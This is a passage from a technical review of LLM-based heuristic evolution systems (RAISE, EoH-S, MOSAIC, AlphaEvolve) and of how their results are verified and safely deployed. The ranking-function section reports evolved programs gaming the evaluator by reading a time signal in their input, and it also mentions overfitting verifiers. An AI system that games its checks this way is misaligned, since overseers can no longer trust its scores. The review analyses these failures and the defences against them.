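Liu, Figalli and colleagues describe RAISE as competitive on its original distribution, but they report no packing results on Weibull items, so it is unknown how much the protection reduces performance there. Their other two tasks give some indication, because those searches used uniform distributions and the tests included them. In online job-shop scheduling, jobs arrive over time and each visits the machines in its own order. In online vehicle routing, each new customer must be added to a vehicle's route immediately. Lower scores are better in both. On new instances like those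 in the search, RAISE did slightly better than EoH in scheduling (1.238 against 1.246) and slightly worse in routing (0.935 against 0.930).

The averages over all five distributions are also close:

| Task | Best hand-written rule | EoH | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 10 machines | 1.356 | 1.228 | 1.227 |
| Scheduling, 20 machines | 1.396 | 1.254 | 1.239 |
| Routing, 5 vehicles | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
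| Routing, 10 vehicles | 0.935 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Routing, 15 vehicles | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.957 |

EoH held up well on both tasks, so RAISE had little to fix. Each average covers only 25 to 50 instances and the paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

The inner search seems to matter for packing. Without it, the average excess rose from 1.95% to 3.60%. When unstructured random changes replaced the nine shapes, it rose to 3.98%, so a poor search for hard instances may be no better than none. The importance of the distance limit is unclear, because Liu, Figalli and colleagues removed it in two experiments that they describe in almost the same words, and the results were 2.01% and 5.96%.

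They print the evolved packing rule and credit its robustness partly to its use of ratios instead of absolute sizes. But the rule fails the scale test from the previous section because it also subtracts 0.002 times the leftover room. Its other terms add up to less than 6, so if a user multiplies every size by 1,000, a difference of 3,000 units in leftover room outweighs them and the rule becomes almost the same as Best Fit. The failure is mild, but the inner search could not have found it because that search never changes the unit.

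### EoH-S: ten rules that cover for one another

RAISE still produces a single rule, which has to compromise between conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, evolve a set of ten, so that at least one does well on each instance. If fᵢ(h) is the excess of rule h on instance i, the score of a set H over m instances is

F(H) = (1/m) · Σᵢ min_{h in H} fᵢ(h).

In each round, EoH-S generates ten new rules. For some, it shows the language model the two rules whose scores differ most across the instances and asks for one unlike either. For the others, it asks the model to revise one existing rule. From the 20 old and new rules, EoH-S first keeps the one with the best average, then repeatedly adds whichever rule lowers F most until it has ten. Adding a given rule never lowers F more after the set has grown than before. The selected ten are therefore guaranteed to improve on the single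 best rule by at least 59% as much as the best possible ten of the 20 would, measured by F on the search instances.

The packing search used 128 Weibull sequences of 200 to 2,000 items and bins with a capacity of 100. The tests used longer sequences and larger bins. The table shows percentages and includes ReEvo, a similar system in which a language model also generates explanations of why one rule beat another.

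| Rules | Search instances, 200–500 items | 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 10,000 items, capacity 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 6.27 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| EoH, best rule | 6.19 | 1.82 | 1.70 |
| EoH, top ten | 6.18 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| ReEvo, best rule | 6.04 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| ReEvo, top ten | 5.80 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| EoH-S, ten rules | 5.15 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The scores for ten rules appear to use the best of the ten on each instance. This is fair when comparing sets of ten, and EoH-S is clearly the best set, but it isn't a fair comparison with Best Fit, which is a single rule. Counting the best of ten alone lowers ReEvo's excess on 10,000 items from 1.55% to 1.08%, and part of such a drop can come from luck.

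If the whole instance is known in advance, a user can get these scores by running all ten rules and keeping the best answer, which takes ten times the computation. In online packing, each item goes into a bin permanently as it arrives, so the user has to choose a rule before seeing the whole sequence. In the warehouse, a set containing Best Fit and the separating rule scores a perfect 0% on both 4, 4, 6, 6 and 4, 4, 2. But both sequences start with 4, 4, and the user must place the second 4 before knowing what follows. If the two sequences are equally common, no online rule can average less than 25%, which Best Fit achieves alone.

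The main text of *EoH-S* doesn't describe how to choose a rule for a new sequence. A user could run all ten rules on yesterday's orders and use the best one today, or train a selector on the search instances, as DSevolve did for scheduling. A fair test would then score the chosen rules on later data. In the RAISE experiments, a single rule from EoH-S averaged 1.83% on 5,000 items with a capacity of 200, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit. This lead is far smaller than that of the full set of ten, though the distributions differed from those in the table above.

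A third way of scoring lies in between. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, allowed each method four heuristics and, for each variant of a routing problem, scored only the one with the best average over 1,000 test instances. With that many instances, luck hardly affects the score, but a user would still need a sample of the new problem to choose a heuristic, so the result isn't quite "zero-shot". On 12 routing variants absent from the search, EoH-S did worse, with an average distance of 22.94, than HSEvo (22.58), which doesn't evolve complementary sets, and the team's own method (22.11). The advantage of a complementary set may therefore shrink when one heuristic has to handle a whole variant.

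### MOSAIC: specialists and instances that evolve together

EoH-S can only specialise in the kinds of instance its search set contains. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves new instances alongside the heuristics and keeps both in a grid whose axes are measured features of an instance. For the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, the axes are how closely the items' values follow their weights and how tight the limit is. Each cell holds one specialist heuristic, up to three instances and written notes on what works there.

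In each round, MOSAIC picks ten pairs of heuristics, favouring those from distant parts of the grid. For each pair, a language model writes code that generates and alters instances. A small evolutionary search uses this code to find instances on which the first heuristic beats the second by as much as possible, and others on which the second beats the first. If the search finds no instances on which one heuristic loses, that heuristic replaces the other in its cells. Otherwise, a shallow decision tree learns which features predict the winner, and instances that match the tree's predictions are added to the grid. A language model then compares the two heuristics and writes the notes, which guide the next programs. A new program replaces a cell's specialist if it scores better on that cell's instances.

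After the search, MOSAIC uses separate validation instances to pick a short ranked list of complementary heuristics. Gungordu and colleagues tested it on the knapsack problem and two routing problems, but not on packing or machine scheduling. The searches started from uniformly sampled instances, and the tests included several other structures and larger sizes. The table gives the average percentage gap between the reference solution and the best result from five heuristics on each instance, for runs in which GPT-5-nano wrote the programs.

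| Problem | Simple hand-written rule | Best competing method | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of 200 cities | 27.84 | 14.05 | 10.96 |
| Vehicle routes for 100 customers | 31.45 | 17.46 | 12.55 |
| Knapsack with 500 items | 0.135 | 0.266 | 0.118 |

In all three problems the whole instance is known in advance, so a user can get these results by running all five heuristics, which takes five times the computation. But the simple rule was run only once, and on the large knapsack problems the simple rule also beat the best of three MOSAIC heuristics, which had a gap of 0.177%. For an online problem, the user could measure the features of recent instances and run the specialist from the matching cell of the grid, but the main comparison doesn't test this.

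Most of the benefit of adversarial co-evolution came from the grid, which lets specialists survive where they are strong, rather than from the new instances. In tests on tours with another language model, freezing the instances raised the average gap from 9.57% to 10.24%, while replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12%.

### A ranking function with no violations

Hard cases can also come from a person who studies the evolved program. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on a simplified version of an open problem in geometry, which asks whether a fixed procedure for repairing a badly behaved shape step by step always finishes. One way to prove that it does is to find a ranking function, a formula that gives each stage a number that must eventually fall. If the numbers are whole and never negative,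 they can't keep falling forever, so the procedure has to stop.

Bérczi ran about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days. A simulator applied the procedure to a list of test shapes for up to 30 steps each, and the evaluator counted violations. At first the number had to fall at every step, but this requirement tended to produce fragile programs full of overfitted special cases. Bérczi then required only that the number reach a new low within every five steps.

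In the first few runs, programs cheated by reading a time signal in their input, such as the number of extra pieces that earlier steps had added to the shape. A program that returns a decreasing function of this count appears to show progress, whether or not the shape is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the input to measurements of the current stage and checked that each program gave the same answer twice on the same input. That check can't detect a time signal in the input, because repeating the input repeats the signal. The final list of 26 measurements still includes a total for the added pieces, which can grow from step to step. Bérczi keeps it deliberately because established procedures use such a record, but over only 30 steps it could serve as a rough time signal.

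Whenever a program passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. The first collection was broad and too ambitious, and the best program went up to 28 steps without progress. On a narrower family of 71 cases, the search found a program with no violations, but its values were continuous and could keep falling without ever reaching zero, as in 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A second program also had no violations on the 71 cases. It returned five whole numbers, which were compared in order, like letters when words are sorted alphabetically.

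Bérczi formed a conjecture from this second program and then found a counterexample. The conjecture covered every shape in a class, so one exception was enough to refute it. Passing 71 fresh random cases would rule out only failure rates above about 4%, and these 71 were weaker evidence because they had guided the search.

Bérczi then extended the collection to 100 cases chosen to be hard, including the counterexamples, and a new search found a program with no violations on any of them. This shows that the search could repair the failures Bérczi knew about, but it gives no independent evidence about whether others remain. Bérczi presents the resulting claims as conjectures.

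### Unrealistic instances, missed shifts and used-up tests

A search for hard instances can find inputs that will never occur in practice. MOSAIC evolved city layouts that include a spiral ring, arcs along the border and a line of cities on one edge, and one heuristic's tour was up to 108% longer than the other's. A delivery company that hardened its program against such layouts could lose performance on ordinary towns. To set a realistic limit from past data, a warehouse could measure the distance between the item mixes of different weeks and use the largest as ε. It could then ask someone who knows the business whether the worst instances found could really occur.

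The distance also determines which shifts the search can find. RAISE compares how common each size is, so sorting the same items from small to large counts as no change, although order alone can reverse the ranking of two packing rules. A shift in sizes can also exceed the limit. About 90% of Weibull items take up between 20% and 70% of a bin, but only about half of uniform items do. Turning one mix into the other would require changing the size of at least 39% of the items, while ε = 0.002 allows about 20% on the reading above. RAISE still did far better than EoH on uniform items, so hardening can help beyond the set distance, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

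Once a hard instance has influenced the search, it is part of the search set and can no longer be used to test the final program. RAISE's tests avoid this problem for the programs, which were evolved without the five test distributions, though the choice of ε may have depended on the test results. A user can also run a new search for hard instances after the program is final, with a different generator and a larger budget. RAISE's inner search tries only 32 candidates each time, but a packing rule can easily run on thousands.

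## Deciding whether to rely on the program

A program that has passed its tests may still not support the claim its user wants to make. Testing on fresh sequences can show that a packing rule saves bins on average, but no number of tests can prove that a construction works for every prime number. The table matches four common claims to the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough |
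|---|---|---|
| This object has the stated property | An exact check of the object | A search that usually gets it right |
| This program works for every size | A proof | Passing tests at many sizes |
| This heuristic is better on average | Fresh instances, and shifted ones if the inputs may change | A high score in the search |
| This heuristic is fit for daily use | The same tests, a trial run and a way back | A simulator alone |

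### Checking one object exactly

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Better methods take roughly n^ω steps for large n, and nobody knows how small the exponent ω can be. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

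The team relied on a theorem by Alman and colleagues, under which any set of numbers that satisfies certain constraints gives a valid bound. They wrote a program to find a good set of nearly 7 million numbers, and AlphaEvolve then improved the program. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU, starting from the best solution its parent had found. AlphaEvolve's changes account for about 40% of the improvement.

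As in circle packing, rounding can hide a narrowly broken constraint. For the final check, Dupont and colleagues therefore converted their solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. The constraints also contain logarithms, which are mostly not fractions, so the team replaced each one with a fraction that makes the constraint slightly harder to satisfy. The main constraint has the form

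E + M·Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where Ω is the claimed bound and E and M follow from the solution. Since log₂ 7 is 2.80735…, a check to four decimals would use 2.8074 on the right. M contains log₂ 5, which is 2.32192…, so there the check would use 2.3219. If the inequality holds with these less favourable values, it holds with the true ones.

Errors in the evolved program would not affect the result, because the bound depends only on the theorem, the final numbers and the checking code. The team was preparing to release the numbers and the code, which others need to repeat the check.

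### A faster verifier that nobody has to trust

Some exact checks are too slow to run on every candidate. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) faced this difficulty in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* when studying MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. They wanted to prove limits on how closely a fast algorithm can approach the best division. Such proofs use gadgets, small networks that translate a problem already known to be hard into the one under study. A better gadget gives a tighter limit. For four groups, they proved that getting within a factor of 0.987 of the best division is NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. The previous factor was 0.9883.

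The gadget for four groups has 19 variables with four possible values each. Scoring it by brute force requires checking about 4¹⁹, or 275 billion, combinations. The team therefore used AlphaEvolve to speed up the verifier, the program that scores gadgets. Each evolved verifier had to score test networks from 20 random models correctly, and the team aimed for one that could handle the largest networks possible in an average of one second. The final version was 10,000 times faster than brute force on 19 variables, partly because it rules out whole groups of combinations at once.

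The verifier was now a candidate program itself, so it could overfit its test networks. Nagda and colleagues describe preventing fast but incorrect verifiers as their biggest challenge. Neither testing on the networks nor having a language model judge the code was strict enough alone, but human inspection suggested that the two together were. Brute force could not compute correct scores for the largest networks, so the team used scores from earlier evolved verifiers that had passed the checks. An undetected error in one of those verifiers could therefore have spread to later ones.

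The published theorems do not depend on any evolved verifier, because the team rechecked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that checks every combination. If the fast verifier took one second on a gadget, brute force would take nearly three hours, which is practical for a final check but not for every candidate. The final check catches any gadget that the fast verifier overrated, but it can't recover a good gadget that the fast verifier underrated, so an error of that second kind would make the result weaker but not false.

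A search can also return extra information that makes its result easy to check. In another part of the study, the team needed networks containing a large set of points with no edge between any two of them. Finding the largest such set takes exponential time, so AlphaEvolve searched for the network and the set together. Checking a given set only requires looking at each edge, and the search reached networks of 163 points.

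### Proofs for every size

Georgiev and colleagues needed proofs for their constructions in the finite-field Kakeya problem. Each point has d coordinates that run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, as on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any suitable p, and the evaluator tested them on many large primes.

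In three dimensions, one program's sets have

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, derived formulas like this one and wrote proofs of them. The team compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and agreement gave them some confidence in the proofs. For one construction, they went further and used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This was possible because the proof was fairly elementary, though long, and Lean's library already contained the results it needed.

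The proof in four dimensions involves elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time. The team also couldn't test the formula against actual sizes, because it allows an error of up to a constant times p^1.5 and doesn't specify the constant, so any finite list of sizes is compatible with it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore checked the four-dimensional proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions.

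Proofs checked by a person and proofs checked by Lean both cover infinitely many primes. A person can overlook a faulty step that Lean would reject, but with a Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the team meant to prove.

Without a proof, a program that passes every test supports only a conjecture. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, distinguishes between proof and conjecture in this way for three open problems. For one of them, Rota's Basis Conjecture, the experiments went no higher than dimension 13. The evaluator typically scored each program on several randomly relabelled copies of a problem and took the worst or nearly the worst result. This stops a program from relying on arbitrary labels, but it doesn't test whether the program works in higher dimensions.

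For the same reason, an average lead over Best Fit doesn't give an evolved rule Best Fit's worst-case guarantee. A claim about averages should also be no broader than the tests behind it. For example, Herrmann and Pallez's results support the claim that FS1 packs better than Best Fit on inputs like those it was evolved on, in sequences of more than about 90 items, but not a broader claim. At 500 items, FS1 uses about 2% fewer bins.

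### Google's data-centre heuristic

When a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to reduce this waste in Google's data centres, starting from the heuristic already in use. They print the result. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

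−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and higher is better. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, three machines would score as follows:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 4 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |

The two ratios favour machines on which the job takes equal shares of both resources, so that neither runs out early. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, and the machine that the job would fill exactly, which Best Fit would choose, ranks last.

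The function only ranks machines that can already run the job, so every assignment is valid even if the function is bad. If the sign of the score were reversed, each job would still go to a machine that can run it, but the function would rank highest the machines where the job takes the most unequal shares. In packing, a function that always ranks an empty bin first never overfills a bin, but it uses 100 bins of capacity 100 for 100 items of size 10, which would fit in ten. FSW also ranked only bins with enough room, and it did badly in the benchmark by Sim and colleagues.

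As printed, the function divides by zero if a job requests no memory. The surrounding code needs a default ranking to use when the function raises an error, returns an undefined score or responds too slowly.

Novikov and colleagues required stronger evidence when evolved code could produce wrong results. AlphaEvolve made one GPU program for language models 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs during the search, and human experts later confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. A change to an arithmetic circuit for Google's chips had to pass formal checks that the circuit still functioned correctly before manufacture, after which errors are hard to fix.

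The new scheduling heuristic beat the old one on unseen workloads, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. But the reported gain of 0.7% of Google's computing resources is hard to assess. Novikov and colleagues give no margin of error, don't report the size of the gain in the simulator, and don't explain whether they compared the fleet before and after the change or ran both heuristics at the same time. A before-and-after comparison could include improvements caused by changes in workloads or hardware. They also don't describe a staged trial or a plan for returning to the old heuristic. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that the new heuristic had been in production for over a year. A serious undetected failure is therefore unlikely, but the long period of use doesn't make the estimate of the gain more precise.

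### A trial run

A trial can begin without any risk to the business if the evolved rule only records where it would put each live arrival while the existing rule does the packing. For online packing, this gives an exact bin count as long as the packing doesn't influence which items arrive. The trial is less accurate in a data centre, because the choice of machine can affect how long a job runs. The next step is to use the evolved rule at one site or for a small share of the work.

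Small gains take a long time to confirm. Suppose the new rule saves 0.7 points a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. By the formula 2s/√n, the margin of error falls to 0.7 points only after 74 days. A serious failure could show up on the first day, so the trial needs a limit on losses and a prior decision about who can stop it, as well as a planned length. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, leaves such decisions to people. InfoQ (2026) quotes the company as saying that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

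### An automatic return to Best Fit

In online packing, the way back can be automatic. The system simulates Best Fit on the same arrivals and switches to it for the rest of the sequence if the evolved rule has used more than 2% more bins:

```python
switched = False

def place(item):
    global switched
    best_fit(item, simulated_bins)
    if len(real_bins) > 1.02 * len(simulated_bins):
        switched = True
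    rule = best_fit if switched else evolved_rule
    rule(item, real_bins)
```

This guarantees a limit on the total number of bins, whatever items arrive. Let S₁ be the total size of the items packed before the switch, divided by the bin capacity, and S₂ the same for the later items. All but at most one of Best Fit's bins are more than half full, so Best Fit would have used fewer than 2S₁ + 1 bins before the switch. The real packing has at most 2% more than that, plus the one bin that took it over the limit. Afterwards, Best Fit opens fewer than 2S₂ + 1 new bins. The total is therefore less than

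1.02(2S₁ + 1) + 1 + 2S₂ + 1 ≤ 2.04(S₁ + S₂) + 3.02.

Any packing needs at least S₁ + S₂ bins, so the fallback uses at most about twice the optimal number on long sequences.

The fallback does not guarantee that the final total stays within 2% of Best Fit's, because the items already packed stay where they are. Suppose bins have capacity 10 and items of size 6, 7 and 3 arrive in that order, 100 times over. Best Fit puts each 3 with a 7, which fills 100 bins and leaves 100 with room for 4. If the evolved rule puts each 3 with a 6 instead, it also uses 200 bins, so the check doesn't trigger the fallback, but no bin has room for more than 3. Then 100 items of size 4 arrive. Best Fit would need no new bins. The actual packing needs 50, and switching to Best Fit when the count reaches 205 doesn't reduce that number. The total is 250 bins, 25% more than Best Fit would have used.

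The check can also trigger too early. If 100 items of size 4 arrive, followed by 100 of size 6, the separating rule uses 100 bins and Best Fit uses 150. But the separating rule opens extra bins for the 4s and fills them only when the 6s arrive, so the system switches to Best Fit at the fourth item and ends up with 150 bins. Even a sound rule can trigger the check at the start, because one extra bin is more than 2% until Best Fit has used 50. Herrmann and Pallez found that both FS1 and FSW do worse than Best Fit on short sequences. A fixed allowance, such as 2% plus ten bins, prevents many of these false alarms and loosens the guarantee by only ten bins. Replaying past sequences shows how far behind the rule usually falls before it catches up.

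Some conflict between performance and safety is provably unavoidable. *Online Bin Packing with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Kamali and Shadkami, 2021) studies algorithms that receive a forecast of how common each item size will be. Suppose bins have capacity 100, the forecast is half 1s and half 99s, and 1,000 items of size 1 arrive first. If 1,000 items of size 99 follow, the best packing pairs each with a 1 and uses 1,000 bins. To come very close to that, an algorithm must give almost every small item its own bin. But if 1,000 more 1s arrive instead, the algorithm has already used almost 1,000 bins when 20 would have been enough. The possible loss grows in proportion to the bin capacity.

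Their hybrid algorithm packs some of the items according to the forecast and the rest with a safe rule such as First Fit, in separate bins. But limiting the worst case requires the fraction packed by forecast to be so small that most of the benefit disappears. Another version relies on a known limit to the forecast's error. For bins of capacity 100, its guarantee supports using the forecast over First Fit only if the errors in the predicted shares of all item sizes total less than about 0.35 percentage points.

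These guarantees apply to algorithms designed around a forecast, not to evolved rules. A warehouse can still use the same idea by monitoring the mix of item sizes and returning to Best Fit when the mix leaves the range covered by the shift tests. Monitoring the mix can trigger the switch before the rule has packed many bins badly.

Switching works better when earlier decisions have little lasting effect. *Asymptotically Robust Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Preemptive FIFO Buffer Management* (2026) uses an algorithm that similarly checks against a simulated baseline as it runs, but it clears the buffer when it switches, so the baseline starts with an empty one. *AdaSwitch* (2025) extends switching to problems where earlier decisions have a bounded influence on later ones, whereas in the example with 6s, 7s and 3s, the damage grows with every round. *A Switching Framework for Online Interval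 Scheduling with Predictions* (2025) deals with a similar difficulty in scheduling, where accepting one job can permanently block a more valuable one. A warehouse that starts each day with empty bins limits the damage to one day.

### What reading the code can add

Novikov and colleagues preferred evolved code to a system trained by reinforcement learning partly because people can understand and debug code. Reading their scheduling function reveals the division by zero. It also shows that the function uses only ratios, so measuring memory in megabytes instead of gigabytes changes nothing. The variable names are less reliable, since `cpu_residual` sounds like the capacity left over but holds the share that the job would take.

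Reading a program can also suggest inputs on which it will fail. FS1, for example, never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units in a bin. If every item has size 1, it therefore stops filling each 150-unit bin at 128 and needs about 17% more bins than Best Fit. Herrmann and Pallez use the same reasoning to find a bad case for their own two-constant rule.

Reading a rule's code alone rarely shows whether it will do better on average. Herrmann and Pallez count a program as understood only if a person can predict its results from its code. FS1 comes close to passing this test, but FSW and the EoH rule fail. To work out what FSW does, they had to run it alongside Worst Fit and compare the two item by item. When both use a bin that already holds items, they usually choose the same one. But if Worst Fit's choice would leave less than about 20 units free, FSW usually opens a new bin instead. This threshold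 doesn't appear in the code, and the description is still only approximate. They note that they would have studied a black box in the same way.

Ideally, reading the program leads to a simpler one that can replace it. Herrmann and Pallez reduced FS1 to a version of their two-constant rule, with the constants 7 and 21. On 1,000 instances of 500 items each, this version used as many bins as FS1 in 68.8% of cases and never differed by more than one bin. A simplified rule that passes the same tests as the original is better to deploy, because staff can see which constants to change when the items change.
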